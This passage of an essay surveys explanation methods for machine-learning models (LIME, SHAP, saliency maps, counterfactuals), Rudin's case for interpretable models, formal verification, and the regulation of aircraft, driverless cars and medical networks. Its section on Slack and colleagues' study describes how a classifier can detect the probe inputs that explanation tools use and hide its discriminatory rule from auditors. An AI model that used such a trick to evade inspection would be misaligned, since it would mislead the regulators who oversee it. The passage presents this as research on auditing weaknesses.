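Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough for the researchers to know which words mattered, and it found more than 90% of those words. They acknowledged that no weighted sum is faithful to a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, and suggested telling users how well the sum fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave LIME 1 out of 5 for stability because its results vary with the random copies it generates. Their scores are judgments based on the literature; ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers revised them.

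### SHAP divides the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In their method, SHAP, the players are the model's inputs. The winnings are the gap between this applicant's score and a baseline score, which in the simplest version is the score of an average applicant. The share of input *j* is

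φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than *j*. The term v(S) is the score when the model is given only the inputs in S, so the last bracket measures how much adding *j* changes the score. The factorial weights average this change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose the average applicant has income 0.5 and debt 0.4. The simplest version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs with these averages, so two inputs require four scores.

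| Known about the applicant | Income and debt used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| income | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| debt | 0.5, 0.8 | −0.7 |
| both | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.8 |

Learning the income raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, +0.05. Learning the debt lowers the score by 1.3 if it comes first and by 1.6 if it comes second, so its share is −1.45. The two shares add up to −1.4, which is the full change from 0.6 to −0.8.

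SHAP therefore assigns income a small positive share, even though a pay rise would lower this applicant's score. The share compares the applicant with the average person and does not predict the effect of changing income. It also depends on the comparison group, which the bank chooses. If that group's average debt were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the same calculation would give income a share of −0.1, and income would appear to have hurt the applicant instead of helping.

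SHAP became popular partly because Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score has three properties: the shares add up to the output, missing inputs get nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. But the theorem applies only once someone has defined "missing". Lundberg and Lee define it through the model's expected output given the known inputs, and note that filling in averages is a shortcut that assumes independent inputs and a linear model, which the loan network is not. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so most software estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly.

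### Saliency maps and a test with random weights

Single pixels mean little, so explanations of image classifiers are usually saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that mattered to the classification. The basic kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. For the loan applicant, the gradient is −1 for income and −4 for debt, the same values that the narrow version of LIME gives.

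Plain gradients make grainy pictures, so researchers devised variants. One of them, guided backpropagation, traces the score back through the network and discards every negative signal that reaches a ReLU. Its maps look crisp, but it can lose important information. In the loan network, the signal reaching h1 is +1 and the signal reaching h2 is −3. The method discards the −3 and gives +2 for income and −1 for debt, which are the weights in the first line of the network. The explanation would stay the same if the engineers repaired the network by changing −3 to −1 or ruined it by changing −3 to −100.

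In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for this kind of failure in real networks. In their first test, they replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end. This destroyed everything the network had learned, so an explanation that depended on the learning should have changed completely. The maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer. The maps from guided backpropagation and from guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, did not change.

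For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained smaller networks on them. The networks memorised the false labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Plain gradients again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which an observer could easily have mistaken for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared the test to shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans. If a method produces the same explanations after the shuffle, it was not explaining the link between the scans and the diagnoses.

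Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", so people who judge such maps by eye are likely to accept them. This is a serious problem for a regulator, who would usually see the picture but not the randomised comparison.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version with several objects in each image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) broadly supported the original distinction, since methods that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of image network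 and found that its maps changed a great deal.

The test sets a minimum requirement by ruling out explanations that ignore the model, but an explanation that depends on every weight can still mislead.

### Counterfactuals describe what would have changed the decision

In 2017, the year of the dispute over the right to explanation, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision without describing the model's internal logic. Their example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* is a refusal telling an applicant that their income was £30,000 and that they would have been offered the loan if it had been £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

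The computer searches for an altered applicant x′ who is close to the real applicant x but gets the desired score y′. It keeps the weights fixed and looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises scores far from the desired one, and the second penalises inputs far from the real applicant's. The program increases λ until the score for x′ is close enough to the target. This resembles training, except that the program changes the inputs and keeps the weights fixed.

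The loan applicant has income i of 0.6 and debt d of 0.8. Approval requires 3 − i − 4d to be above 0, so i + 4d must fall from 3.8 to below 3. If distance is measured in a straight line, the shortest route lowers debt by about 0.19 and income by about 0.05. The nearest approved applicant therefore has income of about 0.55 and debt of about 0.61, and a bank that passed this on would be telling the applicant to earn less. The lower income affects the decision, because someone with debt of 0.61 and income of 0.6 scores −0.04 and is refused.

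Few banks would send that letter. They could leave out income and tell the applicant to get debt below 0.6. The search gives the same result if it adds up the changes in income and debt. This advice is better, but it hides the fault in the model. If the applicant takes a better-paid job to pay off the debt and returns with income 0.7 and debt 0.59, the score is −0.06 and the bank refuses again. The advice was correct only if income stayed the same, and applicants rarely change one thing at a time. An applicant with debt of 0.8 would be refused at any income.

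Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The network made a below-average prediction for one black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. Using plain squared distance, the researchers found that the prediction would be average if the student were white and had a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9, although American grade averages normally stop at about 4. They then divided each change by how much that quantity typically varies between students, and added up the results. In the new counterfactual, the student was again white and the exam score rose to 33.5, but the grade average didn't change.

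That is direct evidence that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant. To find systematic bias, they recommend statistical analysis of many decisions. Counterfactuals can also vary from run to run. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, a later program that offers several counterfactuals at once, 1 out of 5 for stability, partly because it starts each search at a random point.

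### One refusal, several explanations

The methods produce quite different explanations for the same applicant. Integrated gradients, another variant, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline case to the real one. If the baseline is the average applicant, the first fifth of the line has slopes of 2 for income and −1 for debt, and the rest has slopes of −1 and −4. Income rises by 0.1 along the line, so its share is 0.1 × (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1) = −0.04. The share of debt is −1.36.

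| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME close to the applicant | −1 | −4 |
| LIME over all possible applicants | +0.125 | −2.25 |
| SHAP, average applicant (0.5, 0.4) | +0.05 | −1.45 |
| Integrated gradients, same average applicant | −0.04 | −1.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | +2 | −1 |
| Nearest counterfactual | from 0.6 to 0.55 | from 0.8 to 0.61 |

SHAP and integrated gradients both produce shares that add up to −1.4 for the same network, applicant and average person, but one method shows income counting for the applicant and the other shows it counting against. SHAP changes one input completely and then the other, and averages over both orders, while integrated gradients changes both inputs gradually and together. Facts about the network can't determine which result is right, because income's contribution has no single value when the effect of income depends on debt.

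All the methods identify debt as the main problem, which is enough for many purposes. An American lender who had to list the principal reasons, for example, could use any of them. But an applicant deciding whether a pay rise would help needs to know whether the effect of income is positive or negative, and the methods give conflicting answers. Because the lender chooses the method and its settings, it can choose the most convenient answer without stating anything false. Technical progress alone would not remove this problem, since a law or a regulator would still have to specify which question the explanation must answer.

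Large models have the same problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which different explanation methods often gave widely different results. It also proves that, without some limit on a model's complexity, several common methods reveal nothing further about its predictions.

### A racist model that looked fair

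These disagreements arise even when everyone is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, asked what a dishonest company could do if it wanted to use a discriminatory model but had to let regulators examine the model with explanation tools.

LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on artificial cases. To explain the loan decision, SHAP used an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 and another with income 0.5 and debt 0.8, neither of whom had applied. In real data such mixtures often look odd, for instance a long criminal record attached to a very young defendant. A program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built a model with two parts, one that discriminates and one that is harmless, and a detector that decides which of them answers:

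- if the case looks real, use the discriminatory rule
- if the case looks artificial, use the harmless rule

The researchers tried this on data about 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS dataset, 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. In the simplest setup, the harmless rule used one unrelated feature.

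| Data | LIME: harmless feature ranked first | SHAP: race or gender no longer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

These figures are shares of cases that the researchers kept out of training. The disguise worked less well on SHAP when the harmless rule used two features: it succeeded in 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. The versions built for LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the original racist or sexist rule, but those built for SHAP matched it on only 91% of the COMPAS cases, 80% of the German cases and 75% of the communities.

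The experiment shows that a regulator cannot clear a model based on LIME or SHAP alone when the company has a motive to cheat. The discrimination could still be detected by other means. The rule for COMPAS rated every black defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk, so anyone who counted the model's decisions on real people by race would have noticed almost immediately. ProPublica's journalists had audited the real COMPAS this way. Such an audit needs real records that include race or gender. A refused applicant does not have these records, and a regulator may have to demand them by law.

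*SHLIME* (2025) proposed a way to prevent manipulation of LIME and SHAP. Günther and colleagues list further studies that manipulated explanations, and a 2024 study that found them hard to audit afterwards. Sovrano and colleagues nevertheless rated SHAP 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, which seems high given the figures above.

### Whether explanations helped people catch errors

A flawed explanation might still help if it led people to notice a model's mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in two experiments.

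The first used two programs that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had learned to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. The other was trained on a cleaned version of the data. On held-out posts from the same source, the flawed program was right 94.0% of the time, against 88.6% for the other. On web pages from elsewhere it scored 57.3% against 69.0%, so anyone who chose by accuracy on held-out posts, the usual test, would have picked the worse program.

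The researchers recruited 100 online workers with no training in machine learning for each of four conditions and asked them which program would do better in the real world. Each worker saw both programs' explanations of the same six posts. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method, and the posts were either chosen at random or selected to cover many different words. The workers were good at identifying the better program in every condition, and did best with LIME and the selected posts.

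The second experiment used the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. The researchers had deliberately made it bad by training it on 20 photographs in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
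| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These results are encouraging for engineers who want to debug a model, but neither experiment included a group that got no explanations. The students also looked at the same images twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time anyway. The researchers also chose mistakes that people can recognise on sight, such as treating snow as evidence of a wolf. Recognising the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data took medical knowledge, and a reader of SHAP's +0.05 for income would have no reason to suspect a problem with the loan network.

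Organisations seem to have adopted the more promising use of explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users. This helps the people who build a model but does little for someone who wants to challenge its decision.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

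The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019) that the field was working on the wrong problem and that institutions should use models people can understand in the first place.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation completely faithful to a model would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even perfect agreement would not make it faithful, because it might reach the same answers in a different way. Rudin accuses ProPublica of confusing a formula that approximates COMPAS with COMPAS itself. Besides counting errors by race, its journalists fitted their own formula to COMPAS scores and found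 that race mattered in it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

Saliency maps have a similar gap. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one explaining why the network might label it a husky and the other why it might label it a flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

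Institutions accept these weaknesses because they believe readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data with a moderate number of meaningful inputs, such as age, income or number of arrests. DARPA's 2016 programme announcement illustrated the supposed trade-off with a graph, but Rudin notes that the graph was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

Rudin's best-known counterexample is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS produced it from Florida data:

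- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

On the Florida data this was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, nearly three-quarters of the COMPAS forms would contain at least one error.

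CORELS searches for a short list of rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules, much as Søgaard's formula penalises a long substitute for a network. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is difficult because the number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS do it in under a minute.

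Two more examples support the claim. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the researchers could see what the model was doing and correct errors in the records.

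Rudin offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. When data are limited, many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. Rudin calls this collection of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The argument is plausible rather than proven, but it fits the pneumonia results, where Caruana and colleagues' readable model was about as accurate as the neural networks.

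Rudin proposes a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurately interpretable models perform on the same task. Rudin doubts that the market will favor interpretable models without regulation, because a company cannot charge for each use of four lines that anyone can copy. The 2021 article *Interpretable Machine Learning* proposes a stricter rule, under which deployers must prove that no comparably accurate interpretable model exists, and predicts that this would nearly end the use of black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

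A readable rule can still be unacceptable. The first line of the arrest model predicts, from age and sex alone, that an eighteen-year-old man with no record will be arrested. A court might well refuse to use it. But the man's lawyer can read the line and object to it, which Loomis's lawyer could not do with COMPAS.

The evidence is also weaker than it first appears when applied to neural networks. COMPAS is not a neural network, so matching its accuracy proves little about deep learning. The FICO contest and the pneumonia data are better evidence, but both use inputs that already have names and meanings.

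In images, speech and ordinary language, a single pixel, hundredth of a second of sound or fragment of a word means almost nothing alone, so a short list of the important ones explains nothing. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. The proposed answer is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. For example, it might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, and they actually base their decisions on these comparisons. But the comparison layer sits on top of a conventional deep network, which still determines what counts as a resemblance, so people can see that the network matched one throat with another without knowing why.

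The gap has since widened for language, and no model that a person can read through comes near the abilities of today's large language models. Researchers now try to understand those models by working out the computation inside them, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Rudin's rule would permit large language models because it allows a black box where no readable model performs as well. The rule matters most in credit scoring and criminal justice, where a bank or court that uses an unreadable model could usually have chosen a readable one.

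## Approving networks for aircraft, cars and medicine, 2016 to 2026

Rudin's rule would still allow unreadable networks in some dangerous jobs, such as keeping aircraft apart, driving cars and reading X-rays. The engineering view is strongest in these fields, because regulators there mostly want to know how a product will behave, and they have long approved products, including many drugs, whose workings nobody fully understood. If tests or proofs can show that a network's behaviour will stay within safe limits, perhaps nobody needs to follow its computation.

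### Proving what a network will never do

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware could hold it. They then trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

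Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests cannot rule out errors in a network, because it also gives answers for all the distances and angles between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore tried formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Their program searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, engineers can study the failure, and if it shows that there is none, the property holds.

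The six-weight loan network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the bank wants proof that the network will never approve anyone with debt of 0.8 or more. The proof covers the four cases for the hidden units.

| h1 | h2 | Score when debt is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 0, refused |
| zero | positive | −3·h2, refused |
| positive | zero | cannot happen: income would be above 0.4, so income plus debt would exceed 1 and h2 would be positive |
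| positive | positive | 3 − i − 4d, which is below −0.6, refused |

The proof covers infinitely many possible applicants, and nobody needed to know why training produced the −3. The same guarantee would be false for debts of 0.6 and above, because the network approves an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.6.

With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It treats each ReLU's input and output as two separate unknowns and at first ignores the rule connecting them. That leaves only linear equations and limits, which a standard algorithm called simplex can solve. Reluplex then corrects the pairs that break the rule, one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit at zero and one with it positive, only after correcting the same unit five times. Meanwhile it keeps narrowing the range of every unknown, and after splitting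 on about a tenth of the units it could often settle the rest without further splits.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | about 110 hours |
| In a given range of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | about 8 hours |
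| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | about 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | ran out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | about 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain that network. The program produced these results without explaining the networks. A regulator can learn from the second row something that holds for every encounter of that kind, which no saliency map could show.

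The proofs have limits, some of which Katz and colleagues point out. Reluplex rounds its arithmetic to save time, so they could not fully guarantee its results. They proved facts about the advice, and left it to later work to show that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. Verifying even simple properties of such networks is also NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case. They could determine whether a small change anywhere in the input range could greatly change the output, but only for small networks. Researchers are still extending the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to convolutional networks, the type most used for images.

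Engineers also struggle to state mathematically what some networks must do, and faster computers would not help. ACAS Xu's inputs have names, so engineers can translate "the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left" directly into ranges of numbers. But a car's camera supplies millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a pedestrian. A formula that did this would make the network largely unnecessary. Engineers can still prove that slightly altering one particular photograph will not change the network's answer, but this is much weaker than proving that a car will stop for people.

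### How Europe plans to certify aircraft that learn from data

Aviation regulators need a way to approve systems they cannot verify completely. Developers of conventional flight software break an aircraft system's requirements into smaller ones and trace each to code and tests, but no individual weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency acknowledges this in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The paper adds that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training.

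Under what it calls "learning assurance", EASA examines how developers produced the network as well as how it performs. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test the system on new data and unusual cases, and watch for deterioration once it is in use. How much evidence they need depends on the risk. A maintenance tool may need no approval if staff independently check all its output, but it does if they rely on that output for safety without checking. Explanations must suit the situation and the person using them, and EASA does not require anyone to understand how the whole network works.

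The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts systems by how much they do without people, from Level 0, which processes information without influencing decisions, to Level 3, which operates with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 it published its first proposed rules, which are detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the rules leave room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. A second proposal is to write these general rules into the regulations for each part of aviation.

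Public comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. By September the agency had published neither its responses to the comments nor the second proposal. Europe had a detailed plan for certifying learned systems, but most of it was still a draft in autumn 2026.

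The EU's AI Act affects aircraft only indirectly, through aviation rules that must take account of its requirements for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the start dates of those requirements. The 2026 amendments spread this duty across more of the aviation regulation but, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, left the existing aviation authorities in charge. Inspectors who already know how to question aircraft manufacturers will therefore also question them about their networks. This seems sensible, since most of EASA's questions concern data, operating limits and the crew's role, which inspectors can ask about without being able to interpret a network's weights.

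### How many miles would prove a car safe?

An apparently simpler test is to put the system on the road and count its crashes. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long that would take.

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car has the same death rate, *r* per mile. Its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is close to e^(−rn). Someone who wants 95% confidence that the car is better than this must choose an *n* large enough that a car no better than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

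e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years without a death to demonstrate their safety at a set level of confidence. If one person died, reaching the same confidence would take about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take roughly 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or four centuries of driving by the same cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety, at least in terms of deaths and injuries, before cars went on sale. They called for new test methods and for regulations that adapt as evidence comes in.

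The calculation also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same. If engineers alter the software after 200 million miles, those miles measure the safety of the old version. Similarly, miles driven on dry suburban roads in Arizona show little about how safely the car would drive in snow in Boston.

Testing a car's safety takes fewer miles when the harm being measured is more common. American drivers were involved in about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the same formula, under four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car had a lower rate. As of 2016, no developer had driven even that far. A large fleet can now do so in weeks, although in practice it will have some injuries and so need more miles. Road testing can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about ordinary crashes long before it can settle anything about deaths.

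### The crash in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and the times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

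| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path; the car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
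| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; a one-second ban on braking begins |
| 0.2 | bicycle | the ban ends; an alarm sounds and the system starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | the operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

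The misclassification in the middle column is the only part of this sequence that resembles a black-box failure, because developers use trained networks for tasks like classifying objects from sensor data. The error was serious, since the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. But the system had detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before the crash, and it failed to act because of rules that people had written.

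One rule deleted an object's recorded movements whenever its classification changed. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system lost its record of this each time it switched her classification from "vehicle" to "unknown object". Because of another rule, the system did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the car was 243 feet from the point of impact and could still have stopped in about 140 feet without exceeding its own braking limits. The system did not brake because it predicted that the object would stay in the next lane.

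Uber also imposed the one-second ban deliberately, because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The system used that second to check the hazard, and the operator could take over, but it did not warn the operator that the wait had begun. If a crash was unavoidable within the braking limits after that second, the system was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber also had Volvo's emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its brakes avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

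That left the human operator, who began looking down towards a mobile phone six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The operator had looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving that night. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators too weakly and doing too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The Tempe crash clearly illustrates EASA's current warning that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

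The crash fits Kroll's argument better than the pneumonia case did. An engineer who reviewed the rules could have spotted the fatal ones without studying the network's weights. Uber changed those rules after the crash, so that its cars would keep an object's history after reclassifying it, brake as hard as allowed even when they could not avoid a collision, and leave Volvo's emergency system on. Road testing had not prompted these changes, although Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles.

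Before the fatal crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor ones in which another vehicle hit the test car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's transport and public safety departments and its committee on self-driving cars had sought no information from the companies to monitor safety. Better explanations of neural networks would not have fixed this, because the state had not asked for the information. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors behind the crash and called on federal regulators to review automated test cars before companies put them on public roads (METRO Magazine, 2019). It does not address who should pay after such a crash.

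### What driverless cars have shown since

Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported that the company's cars had driven more than a million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, later studied 56.7 million such miles, driven up to January 2025. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on comparable roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 Waymo's total had reached about 127 million miles.

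Average drivers would have caused between one and two deaths over 127 million miles, so the comparison of deaths is still weak evidence, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation implies. The evidence on injuries is strong, and it is hard to see how an explanation of the network could have been as persuasive. But the figures depend on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison, and on crash reports, which are filed less reliably for human drivers than for self-driving cars.

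American regulators mostly use such data once cars are on the road. The federal road-safety agency does not approve driving software in advance. It has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and it can investigate defects and press for recalls. California also requires permits, which it can withdraw. It withdrew those of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then dragged the victim about 20 feet while pulling over. State officials said that Cruise had not shown them the dragging. The company disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. The state officials needed the rest of the video, but they did not need to know why the network had moved the car.

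### X-ray networks that learned the wrong thing

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks of the same kind and measured their AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The networks scored close to 1 on unused X-rays from the collections that had supplied the training data, but about 0.75 or less on X-rays from other hospitals.

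The drop came from the training data. Developers had often taken images of COVID patients from one source and images of healthy patients or those with other illnesses from another, so a network could score well by recognising the source without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues used several explanation methods and found that the networks relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images and on how patients were positioned. They built and audited hundreds of variations to make sure that this was not a quirk of one network, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

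The harm was probably small. At least one such model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but DeGrave told the medical imaging magazine ITN that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals fear liability and mostly relied on laboratory tests.

The study supports both testing and explanation. Testing on images from other hospitals showed that the networks were unreliable, and anyone with such images could have found this out without looking inside the networks. The researchers then used explanation methods to find out what had gone wrong. These methods suited the task because the researchers could compare many networks and check their suspicions with further experiments, which a doctor with one patient and one highlighted X-ray could not do.

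### Is validation enough in medicine?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it works. They have also harmed patients with treatments based on mistaken theories about mechanisms. London thinks that if careful trials show that something works, demanding an explanation as well may deny patients a useful treatment, and the explanation could be wrong.

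Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by examining the explanations. They called it a "false hope" that current methods could justify decisions about individual patients. Like Rudin, they pointed out that a heat map shows which area of an image a network used but not how, and they warned that doctors will tend to assume it used the features they would have looked for. They recommended thorough validation on varied groups of patients, and saw explanations mainly as tools for developers and auditors. Slack's disguised racist model supports their view.

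Testing a model at another hospital does not catch every dangerous error. The COVID networks failed on X-rays from another hospital because their shortcuts did not work there, but the pneumonia model's asthma rule would have passed the same test, since other hospitals also give asthmatics with pneumonia intensive care. A trial would reveal the danger only if it measured what happens to patients when doctors act on the model, and that would put asthmatics at risk. Reading the model was a cheaper and safer way to find the problem. London's comparison with drugs therefore works best for products that have gone through drug-style trials, and many medical networks have not.

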